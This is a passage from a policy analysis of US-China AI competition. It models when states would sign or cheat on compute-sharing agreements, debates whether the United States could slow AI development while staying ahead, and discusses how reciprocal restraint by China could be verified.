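The assumption that cooperation has the same value for both sides matters more, because the proposed divisions of compute are very unequal. Suppose instead that each state values the agreement by its share, and that the winner of a race gets everything. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state with 90% never gains by cheating, because winning would add only a ninth to what it already has. A state with 10% gains if its chance of winning is above 11%. If its chance equals its share of compute, it is just below that threshold. At an elasticity of 2, its chance is about 1%, so it has little reason to cheat. At an elasticity of 0.5, its chance rises to 25%, which gives it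 a strong reason. The conditions that make a small share valuable therefore also make its holder more likely to break the agreement.

The model has no drift, so it can't represent the problem that Powell describes, but it can be used to estimate when a leader would sign an agreement. If winning is worth 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. If the leader thought the risk was lower, the follower could offer concessions to make signing more attractive.

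### Slowing down without losing the lead

In 2026 American analysts were arguing over whether the United States could safely slow its own AI development, as Parrack thinks it could. Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) writes in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the country is considering a pause or a slower pace, it must also get serious about ensuring that China restrains itself.

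Rendall and colleagues are more willing to see the United States act first on safety. They argue that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. They think a race could start a war or end with humans losing control of AI, and that the United States might not win it. They also note that American statements could provoke a race. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

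Powell's condition gives some support for slowing down even without a Chinese promise. A leader that slows its research also slows the shift in power, so its rival has less reason to act early. But the leader could easily reverse the decision. By Parrack's figures, an American laboratory that had slowed to its Chinese counterpart's pace could almost double its speed by putting its spare chips back into research. China would therefore want a limit on these spare chips as well as on the current pace of research.

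Reciprocal restraint would require China to reveal the chips it makes, smuggles in and rents abroad, because the United States couldn't otherwise distinguish a slowdown from a hidden project. Limits on research would have to cover the whole country, since the government could get around limits on each company by pooling the companies' chips. China might also have to stop distilling or stealing American models, which would otherwise let it narrow the gap while the United States slowed down. These measures would restrict China's main ways of making up for a small share of compute, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as secure supplies of chips or access to a shared model.

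A Chinese statement of peaceful intent would prove little by itself. Fearon shows that when a state faces no penalty for lying, it will say whatever gets it the best terms, so its rival learns nothing from its statements. Actions that a racing state would avoid are better evidence. Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia H200s is one example, although a government that wanted to race later on its own chips might have done the same.
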